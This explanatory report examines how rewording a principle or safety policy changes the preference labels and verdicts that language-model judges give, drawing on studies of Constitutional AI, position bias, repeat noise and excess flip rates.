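# How Rewording a Principle Changes the Preference Labels AI Judges Give

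## How a written principle produces a preference label

An AI judge is a language model that reads an instruction and one or more answers and returns a verdict on them. Developers often include a principle in the instruction. A principle is a sentence or short text stating what the judge should prefer or forbid, for example that it should pick the less harmful answer. A longer text with the same role is usually called a policy or rubric. Once the judge has chosen between two answers, the developer stores the choice as a preference label and uses thousands of such labels to train another language model. Rewording a principle may change some of these labels even if the principle still demands the same thing. Most direct measurements of how many labels change date from 2025 and 2026.

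People produced preference labels before AI judges did. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well with the preference model. Human labelers were already using principles to make these comparisons. *Claude's Constitution*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how its human contractors compared two responses and selected the better one "according to some principle", such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

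### Why developers use AI judges

The plainest reason to use AI labels is cost. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the usual complaints about human labelling: it is slow and expensive, and raters are inconsistent. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) that a language model could label comparisons for less than a tenth of the price of human annotators. They also trained some models on human labels and others on AI labels, then asked people to compare the results. For summaries, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to a baseline trained on neither 71% of the time, and the model trained on human labels 73% of the time. When people compared the two models directly, they preferred each about equally often. On a test of harmlessness, 88% of responses from the model trained on AI labels were rated harmless, against 76%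 for the model trained on human labels. The prices and models (Google's PaLM 2 family) date from 2023.

Another motive is control. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Constitutional AI* that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to read and summarize. A person can read a short list of principles. The list also saves time when developers change the objective, since they can rewrite a sentence instead of collecting new labels.

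Both advantages depend heavily on a small amount of text. Bai and colleagues wrote sixteen principles for their AI judge and acknowledged choosing them in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes. They added that because the list contains so few bits of information, those bits deserve careful study.

### The labelling step in Constitutional AI

The procedure originated with Constitutional AI, which Lee and colleagues credit as the first attempt at reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the first of its two phases, a model criticises and revises its own answers to provocative prompts, and the developers fine-tune a model on the revisions. The second phase produces the preference labels.

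The developers take a prompt, usually one designed to provoke a harmful reply, and have the fine-tuned model write two answers to it. They draw one of the sixteen principles at random. They then fill in a fixed template, which consists of a line introducing the conversation, the conversation itself, the principle, the two answers labeled (A) and (B), and an unfinished sentence for the judge to complete with one of the letters. A few solved examples of the same task come before the template. In most of the experiments, the judge is a model that has only been pretrained. The developers look up the probabilities it assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text, without having it write anything.

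Those two probabilities rarely add up to 1, because the judge also assigns some probability to other continuations, so the developers divide each by their sum. If the judge assigns 0.29 to "(A)" and 0.21 to "(B)", the rescaled values are 0.29/0.50 = 0.58 and 0.21/0.50 = 0.42. This pair of numbers is a soft label. The hard label would be 1 for A, the more probable option, and 0 for B.

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. They suspected that the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave 70% were right about 70% of the time. If so, hard labels discard useful information. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, it generally ended by naming a winner, and its probabilities were then close to 0 or 1. For these cases they clamped the labels, first to between 20% and 80% and then, with better results,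 to between 40% and 60%.

The preference model learns from the finished labels. Lee and colleagues' model gives each answer a score, and the softmax function turns the two scores *r*(A) and *r*(B) into a probability for A, namely e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)). Training pushes this probability towards the soft label *p*. For a single comparison, the fit is exact when *r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a label of 0.58 corresponds to a gap of 0.32 in A's favour. No finite gap fits a hard label exactly, so training keeps widening the gap. In practice, the scores are a compromise across many comparisons. Bai and colleagues trained their preference model on 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for training the assistant.

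This technique was standard by 2026. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes developers using AI labels either to train a reward model or to optimise the language model directly. Researchers also run the procedure in reverse. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) searched for a short list of principles from which an AI judge could reproduce an existing set of labels, and warned that the results may depend on the exact prompt and principles. Safety testing uses longer texts. A judge reads a written policy and the record of what a software agent did, then returns "safe" or "unsafe".

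### One comparison under two wordings

Suppose a user says their landlord has ignored three messages about a broken heater and asks for a letter that will frighten him into acting. Answer A is a blunt letter that sets a deadline and threatens to report him to the housing authority. Answer B is a courteous letter without the threat, followed by advice on where tenants can get help. The judge applies the first principle on Bai and colleagues' list, "Please choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless," and gives A a preference label of 0.58.

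A near-duplicate appears further down the same list, "Which of the assistant responses is most harmless, helpful, and honest?", followed by a short request to choose on those criteria. It has the same three adjectives in a different order and is phrased as a question instead of a command. With this wording, the judge gives A a probability of 0.47 and B 0.53, so the label goes to B. The principles are real, but the landlord and the probabilities are invented for illustration.

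A flip is a change of verdict on the same answers, and its effect depends on how the developer records the verdict. With soft labels, the flip in this example changes the probability by 0.11, and the score gap that fits the label goes from 0.32 in A's favour to 0.12 in B's. With hard labels, it changes the label from certainty that A is better to certainty that B is. If the judge had reasoned in writing first and firmly chosen a different answer under each wording, labels clamped to the 40–60% range would have gone from 0.60 to 0.40. Flip rates therefore describe the damage to hard labels better than the damage to soft ones, because a soft label can cross the halfway mark with very little movement or move a long way without crossing it.

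In Constitutional AI, chance decided which of the two wordings a comparison met. With sixteen principles and 182,831 comparisons, each principle labelled about 11,400 of them on average. (Bai and colleagues judged that drawing from the whole list gave a more robust preference model than using a single principle throughout.)

The developers also deliberately rewrote some principles because over-trained models had become harsh or preachy in response to harmful prompts. The new wording was meant to steer the judge away from over-reactive and accusatory answers, and the trained models' behaviour seemed to improve. These rewrites changed the content of the principles by adding a requirement that the old text lacked. A developer who rewrites principles to change a model's behaviour also has reason to find out how much the labels change when a rewording leaves the requirements the same.

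### Three texts open to rewording

An AI judge's input contains the principle, the instructions around it (the introductory line, the layout of the options and the reply format) and the answers to be judged. An experimenter can reword any of these, and published work on "prompt sensitivity" in judges does not always distinguish between them. This report is about rewording the principle.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, explain why rewording a policy needs separate treatment. In most tests of phrasing, the correct answer doesn't depend on the prompt, just as an arithmetic problem has the same solution however it is phrased. But a policy defines the correct verdict, so if the verdict changes when the policy is reworded, the new text may simply have a different meaning. The experimenter has to rule that out before blaming the judge. One of their rewrites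 replaces "must not" with "is prohibited from", which keeps the ban equally strong. According to their survey of the field, earlier studies had not varied the policy alone.

The closest evidence comes from rewording the instruction, which has been studied more than rewording the principle. The benchmark *JudgeSense* (2026) presents each of 880 items under two instructions that make the same request in different words, and it reports results for twenty-five judges. The distinction between instruction and principle is also slight, because many judging prompts contain no separate principle and any criterion appears in the instruction itself.

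Two sets of labels can agree equally often with human raters and still disagree with each other, if their errors fall on different items. In an early case, Lee and colleagues compared a basic instruction, which in essence asked which response was better, with a detailed one that resembled the guidelines for human raters. Without solved examples in the prompt, the judge's agreement with human labels went from 76.1% with the basic instruction to 77.4% with the detailed one on summaries, and from 67.8% to 67.6% on helpfulness. The summary figures are compatible with anything from 1.3% to 46.5% of the labels having flipped. The detailed instruction also contained more guidance, so even an exact count of flips would have reflected differences in both wording and content.

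Testing how a judge responds to edited answers is different from testing how it responds to a reworded principle. The *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library, generates tests of whether a judge's scores hold steady when answers are edited without changing their meaning, and its developers found that changes in formatting, paraphrasing and verbosity could all cause failures. Some of this sensitivity is defensible, because a clumsy sentence may be a worse answer than a clear one with the same meaning, but there is no comparable justification when the answers stay the same and only the wording of the principle changes.

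### What else moves a label

The choice of judge can change the label even when the prompt stays the same. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had several models apply the same principles to the same pairs, voting for A, for B or for "not applicable". When two models both considered a principle applicable, they chose the same answer 73% of the time. The baseline within a single model was about 81%, so the change of model accounts for only seven or eight points of the disagreement. The judge's size also matters. In the summarisation task of Lee and colleagues, the largest PaLM 2 judge agreed with human labels 78.0% of the time and the smallest 62.7%.

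The order of the answers can also affect the label. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the answer in a particular position, first or second, regardless of its content. Experimenters measure it by showing each pair in both orders and calculating how far the first position's win rate departs from one half. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did this for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of comparisons with human verdicts. The departures ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, whose favoured position won about 69% of the time. Stronger models tended to be less biased, though GPT-5.4 still had a departure of 0.083. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, which may have affected those figures.

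Position bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 is unremarkable in that list at 0.041, slightly below GPT-4o-mini. But on a collection of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated that Claude Haiku 4.5's bias towards the second answer was about four times as strong as GPT-4o-mini's, and that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost none. Haiku judged 908 pairs inconsistently when the answers were swapped. It chose the second answer both times in 794 of them, and the first answer both times in one.

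*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes in its review of the literature that position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. A label of 0.58 often comes from such a pair. To deal with the bias, Lee and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives an answer 0.66 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, the label is 0.58. Repeating the comparison in the same order would not have revealed the difference. Qwen 3 8B, the most biased judge in Norman and colleagues' test, was also the most repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992.

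The last source of movement is sampling. A language model normally writes by drawing each piece of text at random from the probabilities it has computed, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Reading off the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" avoids the final draw, but any reasoning the judge writes beforehand is still sampled, and a different sample may favor the other answer. Bai and colleagues saw a small gain in accuracy from averaging over five samples of reasoning, but Lee and colleagues found that averaging over several samples lowered agreement with human labels. Some variation remains even at temperature 0. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests at that setting and found a mean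 test–retest reliability of 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench, so some of the flips between two wordings would also have occurred between two runs of the same wording.

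## When two wordings state the same principle

Two wordings of a principle are equivalent if they allow the same verdicts on every item a judge could be given, where an item is a prompt with its answers. Let *V*(*P*, *x*) be the set of verdicts that wording *P* allows on item *x*. Then *P* and *P*′ are equivalent when *V*(*P*, *x*) = *V*(*P*′, *x*) for every *x*. *V* has to be a set because a principle can allow more than one verdict on an item. For example, "choose the more polite answer" allows either verdict on two equally polite answers. The definition depends only on what the principle requires, not on any judge, so experimenters can check a judge's verdicts against those requirements.

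Nobody can check every possible item, so in practice experimenters compare the texts.

### Six things a rewording has to preserve

Weng and colleagues devised a strict check for their policy rewrites, using six dimensions from deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) and from work on how people interpret policies. The table applies these dimensions to a clause from their paper, "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The changes in the last column are invented examples.

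| Dimension | What has to stay the same | A change that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Force | The strength of the verb: must, should or may | "should not share" |
| Scope | The set of behaviours the clause covers | "medical information" in place of "private information" |
| Exceptions | The exceptions and their triggers | Adding "except in an emergency" |
| Burden of proof | Who has to justify the action | Making the user show that authorization was missing |
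| Default rule | The verdict when the facts are unclear | Adding "if in doubt, assume authorization" |
| Implied threshold | How serious an act must be to count as unsafe | Forbidding only sharing that causes significant harm |

A language model that was not one of the judges under test wrote the rewrites. Three annotators then saw each original beside its rewrite and rated each of the six dimensions as preserved, weakened or broken. They gave an overall opinion only afterwards, so that it could not influence these ratings. A pair passed only if all three annotators rated all six dimensions as preserved. Of the rewrites intended to be equivalent, 97% passed the first time. The model rewrote the other 3% until they passed too.

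A pass rate that high could mean that the rewrites were good or that the annotators were lenient. Kappa, the usual statistic for agreement between raters, corrects for chance but is hard to interpret here. Two raters who each approve 97% of pairs at random would agree 94% of the time, so an observed agreement of 97% would give a kappa of only about 0.48. Weng and colleagues left kappa out for this reason.

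Better evidence comes from the rewrites designed to change the meaning slightly. The annotators found a change in 70% of these, so they were not approving everything. They rated the other 30% as preserving all six dimensions. The model may have failed to make the intended change in those cases, or the annotators may have missed it. If they missed deliberate changes, they probably also missed some accidental ones among the certified rewrites.

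### Cheaper checks

Checking by hand that a rewrite keeps a policy's meaning takes more work the longer the policy is, and many experiments use quicker checks. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) used several of these on judging instructions in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had a language model write four paraphrases of the original instruction for each kind of task, and human reviewers confirmed that the paraphrases kept the intended task.

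One check was embedding similarity. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum and 0.80 is a common threshold for high similarity. But they shared few words, with an average vocabulary overlap of 0.38 (the number of words two texts have in common divided by the number of distinct words across both).

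Embedding similarity did not predict whether the wordings would produce the same scores. The ordinary correlation between similarity and agreement was −0.11, which is compatible with no relationship, and the rank correlation was −0.15, which is weak and in the wrong direction. But nearly all the similarities fell between 0.92 and 0.95, which leaves little room for a correlation. These results show only that embeddings cannot separate good paraphrases from excellent ones. Texts with a similarity of 0.6 might well produce less consistent scores. A single similarity score also cannot show which dimension has changed, and replacing "must" with "should" leaves almost the whole sentence intact.

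Subasic and colleagues also asked three language models to rate how similar the wordings were, and the average ratings were 79%, 81% and 84%. Two of these models, GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, also served as judges in the experiment. A model that misreads a phrase may do so both when rating the wordings' similarity and when applying the principle.

For the last check, three people rated whether each pair of instructions required the same evaluation task. The average was 76 out of 100, and the raters largely agreed (kappa 0.78). That average could come from mild doubts about every pair or from a mixture of perfect and poor matches. This check is also looser than the six-dimension test, because two instructions can set the same task with different thresholds. In one pair, the first instruction is "Is the response understandable?" and the second is whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense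 legal explanation may be understandable without being easy, so the correct answer could be yes to the first and no to the second.

### Hard pairs

The simplest of the hard cases is replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from". This changes none of the six dimensions, but other words that change at the same time can alter the meaning. Weng and colleagues illustrate this type of rewrite with "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." A home telephone number may be private without being confidential. Consent normally comes from the person concerned, whereas authorization may come from an employer. An agent that gives out an employee's number with a manager's approval arguably complies with the original clause but breaks the new one.

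"Must not" and "should avoid" differ in force, since "should" leaves room for a good reason to do otherwise. The paper's example of this change also replaces "verified authorization" with "reasonable indication of authorization", which lowers the standard of evidence, so either change could cause a label to flip. The difference in force can decide the verdict when a judge has to call a single action safe or unsafe. It matters less when a judge compares two answers, because if they are otherwise equally good, the one that leaks private information loses under both wordings. Force affects the comparison only if the leaking answer has some other advantage.

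"Be honest" and "do not deceive" differ in scope, although they look like the positive and negative forms of one rule. Suppose a user asks whether their short story is any good. Answer A says the ending doesn't work. Answer B congratulates them on finishing and offers to check the spelling. Answer B contains nothing false, and the user may come away with no false belief, so "do not deceive" gives little reason to reject it. "Be honest" favours A, at least for readers who think honesty includes candour.

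Other readers use "honest" more narrowly, and for them the two rules mean the same thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe the same problem with "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Repeating the question doesn't reveal the difference, because an annotator who always reads the word the same way will look perfectly reliable. Certification can miss it too. Three annotators who all read "honest" narrowly would pass "do not deceive" as an equivalent, and a judge that read "honest" broadly would then appear unstable.

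Moving an exception to the front of a policy is harder to classify. In an example from Weng and colleagues, the reworded policy first permits sharing once the agent has verified authorization, then states that sharing without verified authorization is a violation. They count the two versions as equivalent because they treat a policy as a decision rule, where the judge has to apply every clause and the order implies no priority. They accept that the new order may make one part more noticeable, but hold that this shouldn't affect the verdict.

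Weng and colleagues' example of putting the exception first closely resembles another rewrite that they classify as a change of meaning. That rewrite also begins with the acceptable case. It says that the agent behaves appropriately when it verifies authorization before sharing, then describes sharing without verification as unsafe. Weng and colleagues do not certify rewrites of this type because starting from safe behaviour may change a reader's default verdict when the evidence is incomplete. Putting the exception first could have the same effect. Neither version states what to do in cases of doubt, so the distinction depends on what the annotators assume about those cases. The classification matters because, for three of the four main judges, moving the exception changed more verdicts than the other two kinds of certified rewrite did.

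### A question and its negation

A judge that finds a text toxic should say yes when asked whether it is toxic and no when asked whether it is non-toxic. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, put such pairs of questions to fourteen judges. The judges had to decide whether an answer was true, whether a response gave usable help towards a prohibited goal, whether a text was toxic and whether a sentence was grammatical. Each task had 1,000 items, except the one about prohibited goals, which had 300. The judges reasoned in writing before answering, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if a judge gave the same answer to both questions.

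No judge was fully consistent. GPT-5-mini did best, with an average of 5.69% inconsistent pairs over the four tasks, followed by GPT-5 at 5.77%. The largest Llama and Qwen models in the test, with 70 to 72 billion parameters, were between 7% and 8%. Very small models did worse than coin-flipping would: Llama 3.2 1B was inconsistent on 66% of pairs and Qwen 2.5 3B on 60%. Larger models were not always more consistent. Qwen 2.5 14B was inconsistent on only 4.3% of the grammar items but on 70.9% of the toxicity items. These are raw rates, so they include any repeat noise (how often a judge changes its answer when given the identical prompt again).

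A consistent judge says yes to exactly half of the questions, because each pair should get one yes and one no. A lean towards one answer across many items can be measured against that half. Hwang and colleagues found that the Llama models leaned towards yes and OpenAI's models towards no, mostly by one or two percentage points. The Qwen models were mixed, and Qwen 2.5 3B leaned towards no by 18 points.

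Whether the two questions are equivalent depends partly on the predicate. "Toxic" and "non-toxic" are close to exact opposites, but "provide" and "avoid", which the researchers used for prohibited goals, are not. An off-topic response doesn't provide harmful guidance, but it would be odd to say that it avoids doing so. The wording can also change which claim needs evidence. A judge that answers no whenever the evidence falls short will answer no to both questions about a borderline text, so the text is labeled non-toxic under one wording and toxic under the other. That habit could explain some of the tendency to answer no, though not the Llama models' tendency to answer yes.

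Some contradictions are too blatant for either explanation. In one example, a user wanted a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving away their login details). When asked whether the response provided guidance towards that goal, the judge answered yes, on the grounds that the message misled users into changing their credentials. When asked whether the response avoided such guidance, the judge also answered yes, on the grounds that the message only suggested changing passwords and gave no way of capturing them.

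Hwang and colleagues present their pairs as a stress test and acknowledge that prompts used in practice usually differ in several ways at once. Each of the four tasks also concerns a single text rather than a pair. The study did not include the corresponding test for preference labels, which would be to ask which of two answers is worse instead of which is better.

### Why the labels should match

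The case for expecting the same label under both wordings has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A preference label should depend only on the item and on what the principle means.
2. The two wordings mean the same.
3. So the judge should give the same label under both.

A judge should give the same labels under two wordings of the same principle, apart from the changes that occur when it judges the same wording repeatedly. Certification supports the claim that the two wordings state the same principle, so label changes beyond this repeat noise count against the judge.

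One practical reason for labels to depend on a principle's meaning rather than its wording is that developers write principles to control the labels. If the labels also respond to clause order or a choice of synonym, they vary in ways nobody chose. Subasic and colleagues also draw on philosophy to support this premise. Gottlob Frege held that the parts of a sentence and how they combine determine its meaning, and Richard Montague built a formal theory that computes truth conditions independently of surface form. On accounts of rationality such as Daniel Dennett's, a rational agent's actions depend on the content of its beliefs, not on how it represents them.

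Decision theorists call a similar requirement description invariance, which means that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same choice. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman considered it so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. Researchers also apply it to human annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues list consistency across equivalent wordings among the marks of a genuine preference, along with stability over time and a connection to what people actually choose.

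The premise that the wordings mean the same thing is easier to challenge, because there are almost no exact synonyms. "Private" and "confidential" were an earlier example, as were "understandable" and "easy to comprehend". Rewording a whole sentence allows more freedom than replacing a single word, since one phrase can restore meaning that another has lost, but each substitution can also shift the meaning.

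### What a drafter's choice of words can reveal

A different objection applies even to wordings with exactly the same literal content, because a reader may learn something from the drafter's choice between them. Psychologists developed this objection to defend people against the charge of irrationality. In a well-known experiment, participants rated beef more highly when researchers described it as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". The two descriptions are logically equivalent, meaning that if either is true the other must be. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that to show the participants were irrational, the descriptions must also be information equivalent, meaning that the speaker's choice between them tells the listener nothing relevant.

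Speakers often break that condition because they tend to describe something by whatever stands out about it. Sher and McKenzie explain in *Framing Effects* that speakers are more likely to mention a research team's success rate if the team is impressive overall than if it is incompetent but has the same record. A listener who thinks better of the team after hearing "success rate" is therefore using real evidence. Leong (2017) describes two other explanations of such effects. In one, calling beef "lean" brings up pleasant associations. In the other, the word leads people to retrieve favourable evidence first, and so to retrieve more of it. Both explanations treat the effect as a bias, because neither the associations nor the order of retrieval has anything to do with the quality of the beef.

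An experiment on sentence structure favours the view that readers draw inferences from wording. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 American adults a report that girls and boys perform equally well in mathematics. Half read that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and half read the reverse. They then had to say which group was naturally more skilled. Among participants who did not cite the comparison as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% did when girls were. Among those who did cite it, the figures were 51% and 29%.

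The researchers also used invented groups to test how well participants could infer a speaker's beliefs from such sentences. People who had chosen the group that served as the standard got 80% of these questions right, compared with 70% for the others. Better inference of a speaker's beliefs was associated with a stronger framing effect. But the report said that the groups performed equally, so even a competent inference about the speaker's beliefs could be a poor guide to the facts. The question also gave participants no option to answer that the groups were equal.

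Readers can also infer things that a principle doesn't state from how it is worded. If a developer begins a privacy rule with the conditions under which sharing is acceptable, a reader might conclude that such cases are common, or that the developer wants some leniency. A language model trained on human writing could have learned to draw similar conclusions. Subasic and colleagues think this sensitivity explains the instability they observed. They point out that asking whether a response is "clear *and easy*" suggests that ease can't be taken for granted, which may lead the judge to apply a stricter standard. Their experiment did not test this explanation against others, such as a simple response to familiar strings of words.

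The objection exploits an ambiguity in the word "means". In a narrow sense, the meaning of a principle is what it requires of each item. Many pairs of wordings then mean the same, but it is less clear that a judge should consider nothing else, because a hint about the drafter's intentions may help it apply a vague term. In a wide sense, meaning includes everything a reader can reasonably infer from the drafter's choice. A judge plainly should respond to meaning in that sense, but hardly any two wordings share it. The argument works only if "means" has the same sense in both premises. (Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, uses framing effects to study where philosophers should draw the line between the two.)

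The narrow sense is the right one for the rewording experiments. A language model produced the certified rewrites from a policy with fixed content, so the choice of wording gave no information about what anyone wanted. A judge that inferred leniency from the new clause order would be mistaken, though the same inference might be sensible if a human had drafted the rewrite. The objection may show that the judge's inference was reasonable, but it doesn't help a developer who meant the same thing by both wordings and received different labels.

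### Tolerance and clear items

Experimenters can learn from flips even though no paraphrase is perfect. Let *q* be the share of items on which two wordings require different verdicts. A judge that applied both wordings perfectly would flip on exactly that share. For example, if a slightly loose synonym changes the correct verdict on 10 of 1,000 comparisons, a perfect judge would flip on 1% of them. Flips beyond *q* and beyond the noise seen when the same wording is repeated need another explanation.

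Weng and colleagues build in a tolerance of this kind. A judge passes if its excess flip rate (its flip rate under rewording minus its repeat noise) stays below five percentage points, which they chose in advance as the smallest effect of practical importance. They did not derive that limit from an estimate of *q*, which would require people to apply both wordings to the same items. Earlier work on human annotation suggests that *q* may not be negligible. In one study that Subasic and colleagues cite, rewording the guidelines lowered annotators' agreement from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, even though they confirmed that the task was the same.

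The other reply is to test on items where small differences in meaning can't matter. The reason comes from *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025). Description invariance assumes that a rational person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Real values are often too imprecise for that. The paper's example is a person who gives one attribute between two and three times the weight of another.

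The same arithmetic applies to a principle that favors helpful and harmless answers without saying how to weigh the two. Suppose helpfulness counts *w* times as much as harmlessness, with *w* anywhere from 2 to 3. Answer A scores 5 on both. If answer B scores 4 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, A leads by *w* − 1, which is positive throughout the range, so A should win. If B instead scores 7.5 for harmlessness, A leads by *w* − 2.5, which is −0.5 when *w* is 2 and +0.5 when *w* is 3, so the principle doesn't determine which answer should win.

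Two wordings of the same principle allow the same verdicts. When the principle doesn't settle whether response A or B is better, a judge can choose A under one wording and B under the other without misapplying either. Equivalent wordings therefore require the same label only when the principle allows a single verdict.

Weng and colleagues drew 150 clear and 150 ambiguous items from ASSEBench, a collection of records of software agents' actions. Each record has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. An item is clear if the labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. Switching from the strict standard to the lenient one doesn't change the human label on a clear item, so a paraphrase that accidentally makes the principle slightly more lenient shouldn't change the judge's verdict either. Clear items are a weaker safeguard against paraphrases that accidentally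 change a principle's scope or exceptions, because the two standards differ only in strictness.

In one case, an agent had correctly refused a plainly illegal request. The judge labeled the refusal unsafe in every run under the original policy, but labeled it safe when the policy's exception came first, even though the exception had nothing to do with the request. An inference about the drafter's intentions would not easily explain this change. The new verdict also appears to be correct, so the judge was consistently wrong under the original wording.

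## Separating the effect of wording from the judge's own noise

A judge that changes its verdict after a rewording might have changed it even if the prompt had stayed the same. Weng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, flipped on about 7.9% of items under equivalent rewrites of a safety policy, compared with 4.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But GPT-5.4-mini also changed its verdict 6.8% of the time when it received the identical prompt again, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 0.7% of the time. Rewording therefore added 3.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 1.1 for GPT-5.4-mini, too few to distinguish from zero, so Claude Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to wording despite its lower raw flip rate.

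### From flips to excess flips

The flip rate is the share of items on which the judge gives different verdicts under two wordings. The excess flip rate corrects for the judge's own noise by subtracting repeat noise from the flip rate.

Weng and colleagues estimated repeat noise by running the original prompt three times at temperature 0 and comparing each pair of runs. An item contributes nothing to the noise if all three runs agree, and two thirds if they split two to one, because two of the three pairs then disagree. GPT-5.4-mini's noise of 6.8% means that the runs split on about one item in ten. Doubling the runs to six changed the excess flip rates by at most 0.8 points.

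Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers. 40 verdicts flip when the same prompts are rerun, and 90 flip when the principle is reworded. The repeat noise is 4%, the flip rate under rewording is 9%, and the excess is 5 percentage points.

Wording alone would reverse slightly more than 5% of verdicts. If noise and wording both reverse the same verdict, the reversals cancel and no flip appears. Let *n* be the repeat noise and *w* the share of verdicts that wording alone would reverse. If the two act independently, a flip appears when exactly one of them acts, so the flip rate is *n* + *w* − 2*nw*. Setting this to 0.09 with *n* = 0.04 gives *w* = 0.05/0.92, or about 5.4%.

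An excess of 5 points from 1,000 pairs also has a margin of error of one or two points, depending on whether the same pairs flip in both tests. Weng and colleagues calculated that when repeat noise is 5%, detecting an excess of 5 points takes about 185 items and detecting 3 points takes 477. Of their main judges, only GPT-5.4-mini judged that many. They estimated the margins of error with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and records how much the result varies. They resampled whole items instead of single verdicts because verdicts on the same item tend to be correlated, and treating them as independent would make the result look too precise.

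*JudgeSense* uses the same subtraction but counts agreements instead of flips. It takes the judge's agreement across two wordings and subtracts its agreement when an identical prompt is repeated. In the example, this gives 0.91 − 0.96 = −0.05, where the minus sign means that rewording lowers agreement.

To measure the judge's own noise, *JudgeSense* repeats both wordings and averages their disagreement rates, whereas Weng and colleagues repeated only the original. Suppose a judge calls a borderline item unsafe in 60% of runs under the original policy and in 90% under the rewrite. Two runs of the original disagree 48% of the time, and a run of the original disagrees with a run of the rewrite 42% of the time. Subtracting only the original's noise gives an excess of −6 points, even though the rewrite had a large effect. Two runs of the rewrite disagree 18% of the time, so averaging the two noise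 rates gives 33% and an excess of 9 points.

The excess can be negative. GPT-5.4-mini had an excess of −2.9 points on one of the two main collections of items, which Weng and colleagues attribute to higher noise on its short, formulaic records. The one-sided baseline may also have contributed, and so may their use of the majority verdict from the three original runs as each item's reference point. A majority is steadier than a single run, so counting flips against it would make the excess too low.

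### When the judge is too noisy

Subtracting the judge's noise works well when the judge is consistent, but badly when its verdicts vary a lot between repeated runs. The table assumes that wording alone would reverse 10% of verdicts and that noise acts independently.

| Repeat noise | Flip rate after rewording | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 points |
| 4% | 13.2% | 9.2 points |
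| 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| 25% | 30% | 5 points |
| 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 points |

If a judge picks each response 50% of the time, its verdicts are random, and they stay random even if a rewording reverses every one. An excess of zero can therefore come from a judge that is unaffected by wording or from one whose verdicts are too random to show any effect.

*JudgeSense* gives a formula that doesn't require the independence assumption. If the judge gives verdict *k* with probability *p*ₖ under one wording and *q*ₖ under the other, the expected loss of agreement on an item is half the sum of (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)². With two verdicts, this is the square of the change in probability. In the landlord example, rewording moved the probability of answer A from 0.58 to 0.47. The expected loss of agreement would be 0.11², or 1.2 percentage points, for a judge that draws its verdict at random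 from those probabilities, while a judge that always reports the more probable answer would change its verdict every time.

A squared difference is above zero whenever the two wordings produce even slightly different probabilities. *JudgeSense* concludes that rejecting an effect of exactly zero mostly shows that the sample was large. It also tests whether the loss exceeds two points, a threshold that the paper acknowledges was set after seeing the first judge's results.

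The developers also showed noise hiding an effect of wording in a real judge. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same items both directly and through an agent harness, which is software that manages a model as it carries out tasks. The harness sent items in batches of fifty, and the developers could not set the temperature. When called directly, the judge repeated its rating of a text's coherence 99.8% of the time with the same wording and 79.2% of the time after rewording, a drop of 20.6 points. Through the harness, the figures were 68.4% and 56.0%, a drop of 12.4 points. The share of ratings that changed after rewording was more than twice as high through the harness, but the measured effect of wording was 40% smaller.

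*JudgeSense* interprets a judge's result on a task only if the judge gives the same answer at least 90% of the time when a prompt is repeated exactly. It reports results below that threshold but leaves them out of its conclusions. One judge below the threshold had a repeat agreement of only 0.789, and its replies were unreadable almost three times as often under one wording as under the other. Much of its apparent sensitivity to wording came from failures to follow the reply format.

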